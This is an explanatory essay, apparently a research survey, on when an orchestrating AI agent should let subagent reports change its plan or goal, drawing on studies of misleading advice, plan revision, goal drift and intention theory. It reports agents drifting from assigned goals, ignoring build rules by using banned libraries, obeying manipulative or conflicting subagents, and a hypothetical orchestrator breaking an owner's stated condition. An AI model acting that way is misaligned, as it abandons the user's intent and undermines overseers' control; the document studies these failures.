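A warning in the agent's instructions that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 points under misleading advice. A more elaborate method recovered 36.4. It uses three separate model calls: one works out which action the adviser wants, another rates that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action without seeing either. The system then updates λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is. If *v* is the rating and *P* is the new probability that the adviser is helpful,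 given that rating, the update is

λ<sub>new</sub> = λ + α|*v*|(*P* − λ)

with α set to 0.5. When the adviser's action and the agent's own choice differ, the system picks the adviser's only if λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

Both remedies also made the agents worse at using good advice, by 17.2 points for the elaborate method and 15.6 for the warning. The formula suggests why. If λ starts at 0.5, *P* is (1 + *v*)/2, and a first suggestion with a positive rating *v* raises λ to 0.5 + *v*²/4. For an agent with a τ of 0.7, the system follows that suggestion only if *v* is above about 0.89. Helpful advice had an average rating of 0.537, which raises λ only to about 0.57. An adviser could earn more trust over several steps, but the agent made only one choice in the shopping and code tasks.

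τ could be much lower for an orchestrator, because the orchestrator may have little information about the code its subagents have read. It would then follow far more of their proposals, and stopping bad ones would depend mostly on the rating. In the checkout case, a model call given only the two-second target would rate removing the panel highly. It would need the owner's whole request to detect that the proposal breaks one of the owner's conditions.

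## When reports from below correct a poor plan

An orchestrator that becomes too wary of advice pays a serious price, because its subagents often learn things that ought to change its plan.

The argument for letting subagent reports correct the plan is that the orchestrator makes the plan before anyone has done the work. Subagents are the first to meet the obstacles, and some faults in a request appear only when someone tries to carry it out. An orchestrator that ignores their reports therefore keeps following a plan it made when it knew least about the task.

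Planning early is a weakness only if the work can reveal something the orchestrator couldn't have learned beforehand. Copying 200 product photos into a new folder probably won't, but building a large program often will. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes experiments at Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, and writes that "the right division of work isn't obvious at the start". According to *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026), feedback lets an agent drop a step that can't work, revise a wrong assumption or change the direction of its plan.

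A subagent that meets an obstacle first can help correct the plan only if it recognises the obstacle, describes it accurately and reports it while the orchestrator can still act. The obstacle must also come from the task itself, since a subagent that misuses a tool will meet many obstacles unrelated to the plan.

A report shows that a request is faulty only if it shows that the request doesn't serve what the user wanted. The payment report in the checkout case did this by showing that slow loading wasn't why most customers left. A subagent that finds a task difficult has learned only how much effort it will take, and the user may still want it done.

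An orchestrator has reason to change how it pursues a goal when it planned early or when unexpected obstacles arise. Of the four kinds of change described earlier, a fault in the request justifies only correcting the request. None of these reasons justifies replacing the user's goal.

### How long a bad brief lasts

In many systems, the orchestrator can change a subagent's brief only by waiting for it to finish and starting another. Feng and colleagues calculate how long that wait is. Suppose a subagent works for *H* steps and its brief stops fitting the situation at a random moment, with every moment equally likely. The delay *D* before the orchestrator can respond is then *H*/2 on average, and the chance that it responds within δ steps is

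*P*(*D* ≤ δ) = δ/*H*, for δ up to *H*

With a budget of 30 steps, the default in most of the tests, the average delay is 15 steps. If the problem can be repaired only within the next 3 steps, the orchestrator is in time in one case out of ten.

Shorter assignments would reduce the delay, but a subagent needs a minimum number of steps to do coherent work. The calculation also assumes that the subagent continues to the end of its assignment. A sensible one might return early and report that it was stuck, but its replacement would then start without everything it had learned.

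### PORCHESTRA step by step

PORCHESTRA, the research system that lets subagents ask for changes while they work, avoids this choice by keeping the same subagent throughout:

1. The subagent works until it finishes, wants to abandon its approach or needs a change that it can't make itself.
2. If it needs a change, it pauses and sends its status, its request and the evidence for that request. For web research, it must copy the evidence word for word from its tools.
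3. The orchestrator compares the request with the whole task. It can enlarge, reduce, split or remove parts of the subgoal, supply more resources, or stop the subagent and start another.
4. The subagent receives the changes as a new entry in its history and continues from where it paused.

In one test, the user asked for the 2020 population of the island that the longest-lived vertebrate is named after, to the nearest thousand, according to Wikipedia as of January 1, 2021. The subagent identified the Greenland shark, but Wikipedia's current page on Greenland had only newer figures, so the subagent asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator kept the subgoal, added a tool for running code and explained how to query the page's history. The subagent found a figure of 56,081, and the system correctly answered 56,000. If it had used the 2025 estimate on the current page, 56,831,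 it would have answered 57,000.

This subagent made 26 tool calls before it asked for help. A subagent that can pause at any step won't necessarily pause early.

### Results when the situation changes

Feng and colleagues tested PORCHESTRA on 128 scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, calendars, shops and other apps while new events arrive. In 32 of them, called adaptability tasks, an event or a message from the user changes what the agent has to do. The table shows success rates when DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the work.

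| System | When an orchestrator can change a brief | All scenarios | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORCHESTRA | While the subagent works | 55.5% | 46.9% |
| ReAct | No orchestrator; one agent does everything | 44.5% | 37.5% |
| AORCHESTRA | Between one subagent and the next | 43.0% | 24.1% |

PORCHESTRA beat ReAct, the strongest system it was compared with, by 71 scenarios to 57 overall, but by only 15 to 12 on adaptability. Part of this lead may come from a second model, since PORCHESTRA used Gemini-3-Flash as its orchestrator while ReAct used only DeepSeek. When both systems used only Gemini-3-Flash, PORCHESTRA still led by 53.9 to 46.9 percent overall, but by only 10 scenarios to 9 on adaptability.

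AORCHESTRA is a better comparison because it used the same two models as PORCHESTRA and differed mainly in when the orchestrator could step in. Its low scores suggest that delegation helps little on a changing task if nobody can revise a subagent's brief until the subagent has finished.

The researchers then disabled one kind of revision at a time. Success fell by 10.2 percentage points when the orchestrator couldn't change subgoals, 7.8 when it couldn't change context, 7.1 for tools and 6.3 for the budget. They also removed each part of the subagent's message in turn, and leaving out the evidence did the most harm. Without evidence, an orchestrator has little basis for deciding whether to grant a request.

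In another test, the researchers removed a subagent's tools at random moments. PORCHESTRA recovered in 92 percent of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. But a missing tool is easy to notice. A subagent can take much longer when its tools work but can't do the job, as in the Greenland case.

An orchestrator could instead check on its subagents at fixed intervals. The researchers tried intervals of 5, 10 and 20 steps. More frequent checks made recovery from lost tools faster and more reliable, at a higher cost. They also improved results on the adaptability tasks, but could lower overall success by interrupting work that was going well. PORCHESTRA did better overall by letting the subagent decide when to interrupt.

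### New subgoals for the same request

In one GAIA2 scenario, the user asked the agent to add a Sunday wine bar visit with Deniz Öztürk to the calendar and confirm it by email. If Deniz confirmed within three minutes, the agent was to book a cab and message a group of colleagues. Otherwise it was to do nothing more.

The orchestrator first assigned only the calendar entry, the email and a message to the user. The subagent finished these, then paused when an email arrived from someone else. The orchestrator then extended the subgoal to cover Deniz's reply and the steps that depended on it. The subagent paused again for another unrelated email. When Deniz's reply came, the subagent thought the three minutes had passed and asked whether to read it or stop. The orchestrator told it to read the reply and continue if Deniz had confirmed. Deniz had, so the subagent booked the cab and sent the message.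 In AORCHESTRA's attempt at the same scenario, two subagents in turn concluded that no confirmation had come, and the task failed.

The orchestrator revised the subagent's assignment three times without altering the user's request. Under its instructions, the original task is "the persistent contract" and later notifications supplement it. The requirements of a GAIA2 task can change, but the changes come from the user or the simulated apps. PORCHESTRA's results are therefore good evidence for letting subagents influence subgoals, but no subagent in these tests had to persuade the orchestrator that the user had asked for the wrong thing.

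Sometimes a request for revision exposes a mistake in the orchestrator's brief. In another scenario, the user wanted to save every loft apartment in the postal code with the least property crime. The orchestrator already had crime rates for 18 postal codes. It asked a subagent to look up the other 12 and save the lofts in the safest area overall, but it didn't pass on the 18 rates. The lowest rate the subagent found was 12.17. It asked for the missing rates instead of saving lofts in that postal code, and one of the missing rates was 3.44.

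Feng and colleagues use such requests to train orchestrators. A model reviews each request and judges whether the orchestrator could have avoided the problem with the information it had. If so, the model writes a short lesson, which in this case is to include the earlier rates in the brief. A small orchestrator solved 43.8 percent of GAIA2 scenarios before this training and 49.2 percent after it. When it was trained only on which attempts had succeeded, it solved 46.1 percent.

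The orchestrator can also respond badly to a useful question. In a search for an article about AI writing assistants, a subagent correctly reported that it couldn't find the right website and asked for clues. The orchestrator had no more information than the subagent, and it suggested an address it hadn't checked. The address belonged to an essay-writing service, and the system ran out of time.

### Cursor's browser project

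In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how Cursor arrived at upward reports by trial and error while trying to have agents build a web browser from scratch. At first, agents of equal status chose their own tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of one to three, mostly because they were waiting for access to the file, and none took on the large, difficult tasks.

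The team then gave the agents separate roles. A planner first set out the whole approach, a lead agent called the executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end whether to run another round. Responsibilities were now clear, but the plan couldn't be changed when workers ran into new problems. Some agents continued with counterproductive work until the next round.

In the next version, the executor also did the planning and could change the plan at any time. Its instructions encouraged it to challenge assumptions. But it also had to explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the work was complete. It started to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too soon. Lin thinks it had too many roles at once.

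In the final design, planners do no coding. A root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and can give parts of it to subplanners. Workers have no information about the larger system, and each sends one report to the planner that requested its task. The report covers what the worker did, its findings, its concerns and any departures from the assignment. A planner that considers its part finished still receives these reports and can plan again. The system ran for a week without human intervention, and the agents saved about 1,000 code changes per hour at its peak.

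This history fits the argument for upward revision, but the team also changed its models and prompts along the way, so nobody can tell how much the reports contributed. Upward reports also may not have been enough to keep the work on course. In the earlier post, written when a judge still ended each round, Lin says the system needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision.

The reports also failed to correct the team's vague instructions. The team had asked agents to implement the web's technical specifications, and the agents spent their effort on features that few websites use. The team had assumed that the browser would be reasonably fast, but the agents neglected speed until people gave explicit instructions and enforced time limits. The agents also used outside code libraries in a browser they were meant to build from scratch, and stopped only when the instructions for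 a later run listed the libraries they must not use. In each case, people saw the problem in the results and rewrote the instructions. Lin explains that agents learn in training to follow instructions and not override them, "even if they're bad".

Another reason is probably that a worker building an obscure feature meets no obstacle. Its code works, so it reports a success, and nothing in the report suggests that another feature should have come first. Only an agent that looked at the whole browser and knew what it was for could see the mistake. The root planner had the widest view, but its idea of the browser's purpose came from the same vague instructions. The fault in the checkout request was easier to find because failed payments leave a record in the logs.

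### When a revised plan looks less like a human's

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) measured how plans change after a failure, using 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. A model wrote a list of subgoals and tried to complete them in order. If a subgoal kept failing, the model read the history of the attempt and wrote a new plan, which either continued from the last success or started again. The model could replan only once, and the user's task stayed the same.

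The model wrote some plans in plain language and others in PDDL, a formal planning notation that states what each step requires and what it achieves. The researchers compared both with human plans, which they derived from steps that experts had marked as essential. These are the results for their main model, GPT-5-nano:

| | Plain language, before | Plain language, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
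|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched exactly | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Model's steps with no human equivalent | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The new plans were less like the human ones, yet the agents completed a larger share of their subgoals and succeeded at more of the tasks.

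A human plan is one way to do what the user wants, so departing from it isn't drift in itself. In plain language, the model mostly split steps and added new ones, while the share of missing steps hardly changed. It therefore seems to have pursued the same goal in more steps.

The rise in missing steps in the PDDL plans is more worrying, because experts had considered those steps essential. Some of the rise may be harmless. The model was told to leave out completed steps if it kept the old plan, and those steps would count as missing if the researchers compared only the new part with the full human plan. But a missing step could also be a lost requirement, as when an agent finds the shop but never sets it as the home store.

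A higher rate of completed subgoals doesn't show that the revisions were corrections, because the agent writes its own subgoals and can complete more of them by choosing easier ones. Task success is a better measure because it compares the result with the user's original instruction. Task success rose too, so most of the revisions that made a difference were probably corrections. Some drift may still have gone unnoticed, because GPT-5-nano also judged task success, and it agreed with the researchers in only 43 of the 50 cases they checked. Agents sometimes left the website they were supposed to use. One got its information from Wikipedia instead of ESPN, and a lenient judge could easily accept that substitution.

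Aghzal and colleagues also found that the plan was often not the main problem. Even with human plans, the agents succeeded at only 36.4 percent of tasks. One agent tried and failed three times to select an amusement park from a menu. If a subagent reported that the park "can't be selected", the orchestrator might abandon a good step.

How much a failure reveals about a plan therefore depends on who failed. Suppose an orchestrator expects one plan in five to be unworkable, and unworkable plans always fail. If its subagents also fail at 63.6 percent of workable plans, as these agents did with the human plans, the probability that a failed plan was unworkable is

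0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.636) ≈ 0.28

If subagents fail at only 10 percent of workable plans, the probability is 0.71. The orchestrator has good reason to replan when a reliable subagent fails, but when an unreliable one fails, it should probably have another subagent try the same step first. It also has less information than the agents in this study, which replanned from the history of their own attempts rather than from another agent's report.

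### A goal changed from below at Intel

People in companies have faced the same problem with larger goals. Robert Burgelman, a professor of management, studied how the chip maker Intel moved from memory chips to microprocessors, and wrote about it with Andy Grove, then Intel's chief executive. Stanford's business school, where both taught, summarised their account (Stanford GSB, 1996).

Intel had great success with memory chips in the 1970s, until Japanese competitors took most of the market. Intel's share fell to 2 or 3 percent, yet many of its top managers still thought of it as a memory company. Some of the earliest warnings came from managers who returned from Japan feeling that people there had treated them with derision. Burgelman and Grove write that such warnings usually come from middle managers or sales staff, who spend more time outside the company and so see the change first.

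Intel's middle managers also shifted scarce manufacturing capacity from memory chips to microprocessors, through the company's internal process for allocating resources, before top management officially changed the strategy. When Intel left the memory business in the mid-1980s, its leaders were partly recognising a change that had already taken place.

This change gave Intel a new goal if its old one was to make memory chips, but only a new means if its goal was to make money from chips. The change passes the intent test either way, since Intel's owners presumably cared more about the company's survival than about what kind of chip it sold.

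The managers may also have been entitled to move the capacity. Burgelman and Grove recommend that companies have a process for moving resources from declining products to thriving ones. Managers who follow such a process are using authority their leaders gave them, even when the result contradicts the official strategy. An orchestrator rarely has that kind of standing permission.

Intel's top managers could also change the strategy themselves once they understood the warnings. An orchestrator that learns the request is mistaken is like a middle manager, because it still has to tell the user above it. In Cursor's system, workers' reports went only as far as the root planner, and the people who could change the instructions had to find the faults by looking at the browser.

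Intel is a single, successful case, and the account of it comes partly from the man who ran the company. A middle manager who wrongly believed Intel should leave its main business could have sounded just as convinced and moved capacity in the same way.

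## When reports from below pull the work away from the intent

Reports that correct a poor plan look much like reports that mislead the orchestrator when they arrive. Drift can begin when a subgoal replaces the task it should serve, when the record of earlier work influences the orchestrator more than the user's request does, or when small changes add up over many rounds. Most drift experiments use a goal stated in advance as a proxy for the user's intent and measure how far an agent departs from it.

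### When one part of the task takes over

Suppose the recommendation panel now loads in 0.15 seconds and the whole checkout page in 1.95. The orchestrator has met the owner's target without changing anything customers see. But the last six reports it received were all about the panel, and the newest includes a suggestion for saving another 0.05 seconds. If the orchestrator follows the suggestion, it will still be improving the page, but the owner will be waiting for a page that is already good enough.

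*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to identify an actress to answer a question. Its first search, about a film, gave it the name, but it then looked up that film three more times.

In a team of agents, an agent's subgoal often comes from its role. In another example from the same paper, the searchers delivered an answer that met the request, but the verifier, an agent that checks the others' answers, repeatedly rejected it. Each rejection started another round of revision. Shen and colleagues think the verifier gave too much weight to its own aim of approving only answers beyond doubt. Such revisions can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

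A similar problem could occur on the checkout page. Suppose a subagent compares screenshots to make sure that customers see no change. The panel shows new products on every visit, so the subagent accurately reports a difference every time. An orchestrator trying to make the check pass might freeze the list of products, which would damage the panel the check was meant to protect.

A subagent's aim can also conflict with the user's from the start. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, orchestrators acted on such a subagent's answer in 72 percent of cases where another subagent contradicted it.

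### How well a steering agent corrects this

Shen and colleagues built a steering agent, a separate model that watches an agent's work and can intervene before the work ends. At each step it reads the task and the work so far, and decides in about 0.3 seconds whether an intervention would matter. If so, it usually reasons for about 30 seconds and writes a note to the agent. In a multi-agent system, it can attach a note to a message between agents or send the message back for revision.

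To train it, the researchers returned to moments in earlier runs, tried four interventions at each, and compared the results with what happened without one. They scored the importance of a moment *s* as

*q*(*s*) = ¼ Σ |*R*ⱼ − *b*|

where *R*ⱼ is the average result after intervention *j* and *b* is the average result with none. Harmful interventions raise *q* as much as helpful ones, so the score shows only that a moment matters. The steering agent learned which interventions help from a separate part of the training.

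The table shows how steering changed the answers on seven sets of search questions. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Without steering, a single agent scored 42.7 and a team of five scored 42.5.

| System and frequency of steering | Untrained steering agent | Trained steering agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, about one note per task | +1.84 | +6.66 |
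| Five agents, about a quarter of turns | −1.04 | +3.90 |
| Five agents, every handoff | −7.14 | +5.34 |

With a single agent, more frequent notes raised the trained steering agent's gain to as much as 17.11 points. In the team, an untrained steering agent that intervened at every handoff increased turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. It could send work back, so it may have repeated the verifier's mistake. A supervisor's aim can displace the task, just as any other role's can.

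Training didn't remove that risk entirely. With steering at every handoff, the team's score rose from 38.8 to 56.9 on one set of questions that required several facts. But it fell by about three points on two of the three sets of simpler questions, where there was probably less drift to correct.

These scores measure correct answers, not drift, and some of the gain may come from good search advice, since the steering agent's instructions encourage it to name an exact query. The agents doing the work were also small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training relied on questions with known answers, which is a greater obstacle for an orchestrator. The shop owner's request has no known answer, and a steering agent that sees only the request's wording can't detect a limit the owner left unsaid.

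### When past actions outweigh the request

As an orchestrator's context fills with what it and its subagents have done, the user's request makes up less of it. In an early experiment, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) tested whether such a record can change an agent's goal. A model managed a fund's shares in a simulation. Its instructions gave it one goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies in the fund, while emails and news articles pushed it towards another, such as profit. In harder runs, the model had to pursue the other goal first and then switch back to its original one.

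All four models drifted to some degree, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted in the harder runs. They drifted more by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The models then drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. In another version, the researchers kept the user's messages but filled the agent's earlier replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that models continue the pattern of behaviour in their context. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive and advise against using their test to compare newer models.

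Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with newer models. The assigned goal was now to maximise profit, while the messages pressed for lower emissions. They measured drift at step *t* as

*GD*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A*ₜ − *M*ₜ) / *B*ₜ

*A*ₜ is the money in shares that suit the assigned goal, *M*ₜ the money in shares that suit the competing one, and *B*ₜ the total budget. Drift is 0 when all the money is in the right shares and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. With 70% in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The formula uses only the current position, so drift can return to 0 if the model corrects itself.

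Working alone, every newer model kept its drift at or near zero for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let each newer model continue it for another 10 steps, under the same instructions and pressure.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further as soon as they took over. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently. Most models also varied a lot from one run to the next.

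A longer version separated those two. GPT-4o-mini first spent 32 steps reducing emissions, as instructed, and should then have switched to profit. It carried on for 10 more steps before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced drift to zero within its 10 steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but kept the old low-emission ones. An orchestrator could recover from drift just as incompletely, following the owner's condition in every new decision but never restoring a panel it had already removed.

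### Obedience and clear instructions

Testing whether an orchestrator ranks its user above its subagents may reveal little about whether it will drift. Menon and colleagues tested whether ranking instructions correctly protects a model from this kind of drift. They put the profit goal in the system prompt and the emissions goal in a user message straight afterwards. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, yet it readily picked up another model's drift. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom followed the system prompt, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings.

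Clearer instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini pursued the goal consistently only after the researchers specified that the budget included money it had already invested. Apparent drift can therefore be uncertainty about what the goal requires.

The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition, while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, but also mention that a model's own values may affect the result. The formula counts putting the sickest patients first as drift because the researchers fixed the goal in advance, though few people would call it a failure in a real hospital.

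### Why a report may have less effect than a history

In these experiments, the newer model had GPT-4o-mini's messages and actions in its context in place of its own earlier ones. An orchestrator normally receives a short report labeled with a subagent's name, and it keeps its own record of the task. The experiments therefore show that a long history of pursuing the wrong goal can lead a model to adopt that goal when it would otherwise have kept the right one, but not that a 400-token report would have the same effect. A direct test would give one group of orchestrators the full histories of subagents that had drifted, and another group reports with the same facts.

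The result applies more closely to an orchestrator's own record. If the orchestrator has accepted several proposals that broke the owner's condition, its context contains examples of it doing so, and continuing the pattern would mean breaking the condition again.

Raw histories can also enter the orchestrator's context by accident. Rahul Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, had four subagents working on one codebase when the orchestrator suggested checking on them. Garg agreed, expecting a brief summary, but the tool copied a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, into the orchestrator's context. A second check did the same, and the text stayed there for the rest of the session. Garg then added a rule to the project's instructions against fetching a transcript to answer a simple question.

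The transcripts in this incident were real, but the claim that they were more wasteful than the subagents' duplicated work was the orchestrator's assessment of its own mistake. Garg had no count of the tokens each call used, and describes the idea that subagents mainly protect the orchestrator's attention as a belief, not a measurement. Garg also didn't find that the orchestrator's goal had changed. But the incident shows that an orchestrator designed to receive only reports can end up with the kind of history that the trading experiments used.

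### Summaries from weaker models

In *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), one open model began a shopping, travel or search task, and another continued it from either the full history or a summary. When the large Qwen3.5-27B took over shopping tasks from the small Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned the budget and checked its work less often than usual, almost as rarely as the small model did. An orchestrator that picked up this habit could neglect a user's limit without ever rejecting it.

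Summaries reduced the transfer of habits. They also raised the large model's average success on the remaining tasks from 23.7 to 29.9 percent, though it did even better when it had handled the earlier tasks itself. When the small model took over from the large one, summaries cut success from 28.6 to 14.7 percent. Habits from a stronger model may be worth keeping, or the summaries may have lost information the small model needed.

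A summary gave much less protection in *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026). A weaker model started fixing bugs in real software, and a stronger model took over partway. The table shows how much of the quality gap between them the stronger model recovered.

| What the stronger model received with the edited files | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
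| Full history | 36% | 47% |
| Summary by the weaker model | 40% | 60% |
| Summary by the stronger model | 40% | 49% |
| No text | 84% | 64% |

Sol did far better with no account of the earlier work than with a summary of it. A subagent's report is also a summary, often from a weaker model than the orchestrator. But the experiment measured whether the software worked, and a wrong theory about a fault could lower that score without changing the model's goal. The stronger model also had to continue the repair itself, with access to the files, whereas an orchestrator may have only the report.

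### A test on models from late 2026

The strongest evidence against frequent drift comes from long projects. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built browser games from written specifications of 2,500 to 5,100 words. A lead agent planned each game, and an execution agent built it with subagents. Runs averaged about 1,000 model calls and included several compactions.

The researchers sampled the main agent's actions from each quarter of a run and had language models judge whether each action still served the task. They judged that 100 percent of actions did for GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, 99.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1 percent for Kimi K3. Most of Kimi K3's off-task actions broke a rule about how to work, such as starting to code when asked only to plan. Without those, its figure was 99.3 percent.

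The agents changed their plans more than their goals. On the largest tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that followed its first plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent by the last quarter, but every sampled action still served the task. Nearly all of the unplanned work served the goal and typically came from additions approved after the plan was written. A measure that treated the first plan as the goal would have counted this work as drift.

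However, the sample left out steps in which the agent only planned or coordinated, which is when an orchestrator reads a report and decides what to do. The reviewers saw only about 8 percent of the work that followed. If an orchestrator deleted the panel in one action out of a thousand and otherwise worked on speed, such a sample would miss the deletion 92 percent of the time. The detailed specifications also left less unsaid than a shop owner's one-sentence request does. So the result is good evidence that recent models remember a detailed goal through a long project, but weaker evidence that they would notice when acting on a report would take them past an unstated limit.

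### When small changes add up

An orchestrator that handles almost every report well can still lose a condition over a long task. Suppose it keeps the owner's condition about visible changes with probability 0.97 in each round, the rounds are independent, and a lost condition never returns. The probability that the condition survives all 30 rounds is

0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

By round 23, the orchestrator is more likely to have lost the condition than kept it. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping it for 30 rounds, it would need about a 99.65 percent chance of keeping it in each round.

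The assumption of independence ignores differences between tasks. The same average risk can come from a small risk in every task or near-certain failure in a few. For example, if nine tasks in ten carry no risk and the orchestrator loses the condition with probability 0.3 in each round of the tenth, the average risk in the first round is still 3 percent, but the condition now survives 30 rounds with probability 0.90.

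A lost condition may also return, since the owner's request is usually still in the context. If the orchestrator restores it with probability *r* in each round after losing it, the probability that the condition is in force settles towards

*r* / (*r* + 0.03)

With *r* at 0.3, the probability after 30 rounds is 0.91. But past mistakes can make recovery harder, as they did for many of the models that inherited GPT-4o-mini's history. If they lower *r* to 0.05, the probability falls to 0.66. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which agents with high success rates were slow to recover after a change of goal, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee a high *r*.

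Recovery may also come too late. Even with *r* at 0.3, the chance that the orchestrator never lost the condition is still 0.40. A lapse matters little if it affected only a draft, but a great deal if customers used the altered page in the meantime.

The calculation treats a condition as either kept or lost, but an orchestrator can also weaken it gradually. In one report, a subagent suggests showing the panel half a second after the rest of the page. Later, subagents suggest waiting until the customer scrolls, then replacing the panel with a link. Each version is close to the one before, so an orchestrator that compares each version only with the previous one may accept them all. Repeated summarising can further hide the change by replacing the old wording each time. The orchestrator would see the change more easily if it compared each proposal with the owner's original request.

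### Losing a goal and losing what it refers to

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two forms of drift that need different repairs. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from later contexts, as when a summary leaves out the owner's condition about visible changes. In binding drift, the intention is still there, but the agent no longer connects it with the right object. For example, an orchestrator might remember that customers must see no change and still approve removing a "third-party widget", without realising that the widget is the recommendation panel.

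Arjmandi built an agent with separate fixes for commitment drift and binding drift, and tested it on puzzle games whose rules the agent had to discover. To counter commitment drift, ordinary code stored the agent's plan outside the model and showed it to the agent when it acted. To counter binding drift, the system displayed each goal with the objects it concerned, always in the same place. In every version, code also computed in the background which plan the full system would have chosen, so Arjmandi could measure departures from that plan even when the agent had no stored plan.

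With both repairs, the agent never abandoned that plan. Removing the stored plan raised the abandonment score from 0.00 to 1.00, the maximum, while binding errors stayed at zero. Removing the other repair changed neither score, because code elsewhere in the system already checked which object each action had reached.

The jump to 1.00 is less dramatic than it looks because an agent without the store never saw the plan that Arjmandi compared it with, so it had little chance of following it. The result shows that the stored plan guided the agent's actions, but not that the agent had held a goal and forgotten it. The main comparison used one game and three runs per version, and the score was undefined for one of the runs without a store. The agent completed no levels in any of the project's 52 runs. Arjmandi acknowledges that the experiment isolates only commitment drift, since the design prevented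 binding errors.

The distinction still helps in choosing a repair. If the orchestrator loses the owner's condition in a summary, a copy stored outside its context can restore it. That copy wouldn't help an orchestrator that reads "third-party widget" and doesn't recognise that it means the panel. For that, the condition and the subagent's report would need to call the panel by the same name.

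## When an orchestrator should hold, revise or hand back its goal

Storing the owner's request helps an orchestrator remember it, but the orchestrator still has to decide what to do when a report gives it a reason to change course. Since the 1980s, philosophers and AI researchers have studied a similar decision, when an agent should reconsider a plan it has settled on, under the name of commitment.

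### Why agents keep their intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance. Deliberation takes time, and agents need to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. An agent that reopened its decisions whenever it learned something would lose both benefits, so an agent's default should be not to reconsider.

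Despite that default, an agent has to reconsider if it comes to believe it can't do what it intends. Other information only gives it a possible reason to reconsider. For example, someone might arrive at a theatre and find that the tickets cost more than expected but are still affordable. Reconsidering might lead to a better choice, but it takes time and can upset other plans that depend on the first one. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would have dropped after reconsidering, if finding the better choice wouldn't have been worth the effort.

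For example, an orchestrator may have almost finished storing the recommendation panel's product list on the shop's server when a subagent reports a method that would load the panel 0.02 seconds faster. Switching would require new briefs and new tests, and the page already loads in under two seconds. The orchestrator should keep its plan, even though it might have chosen the other method at the start.

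An agent can't weigh every piece of news this carefully, because weighing takes effort. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, proposed a filter that screens out options incompatible with the agent's plan, and an override that lets some of them through for consideration. The agent reconsiders constantly if the override is too sensitive, and misses important changes if it isn't sensitive enough.

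Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that the override must take much less computation than full deliberation, since otherwise the agent could deliberate every time. Cariani proposes reopening a decision when an incompatible option looks valuable enough on some dimension that the agent can assess with almost no computation. Load time is one such dimension, so the suggestion to remove the panel could reopen the decision about it. But Cariani separates reconsidering from revising, and an orchestrator that compared the suggestion with the whole request could still decide to keep the panel.

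These theories describe agents that reconsider their intentions in light of their own desires. An orchestrator works towards someone else's goal, so it isn't entitled to switch just because it judges another goal better.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque's formal definition of intention, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), includes the conditions for dropping a goal. In their logic, an agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* isn't true yet, has chosen that *p* should become true, and will keep that aim until it believes that *p* is true or never will be.

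An orchestrator should stop when it holds the first of these beliefs. Once the checkout page meets the whole request, an idea for making it slightly faster is no reason to continue.

A belief that the goal is impossible is riskier, because the definition lets an agent drop its goal even if that belief is false. An orchestrator should therefore check a claim like the one about the recommendation supplier before acting on it. The definition also doesn't require the agent to tell anyone it has given up, and an owner who heard nothing would keep expecting the original result.

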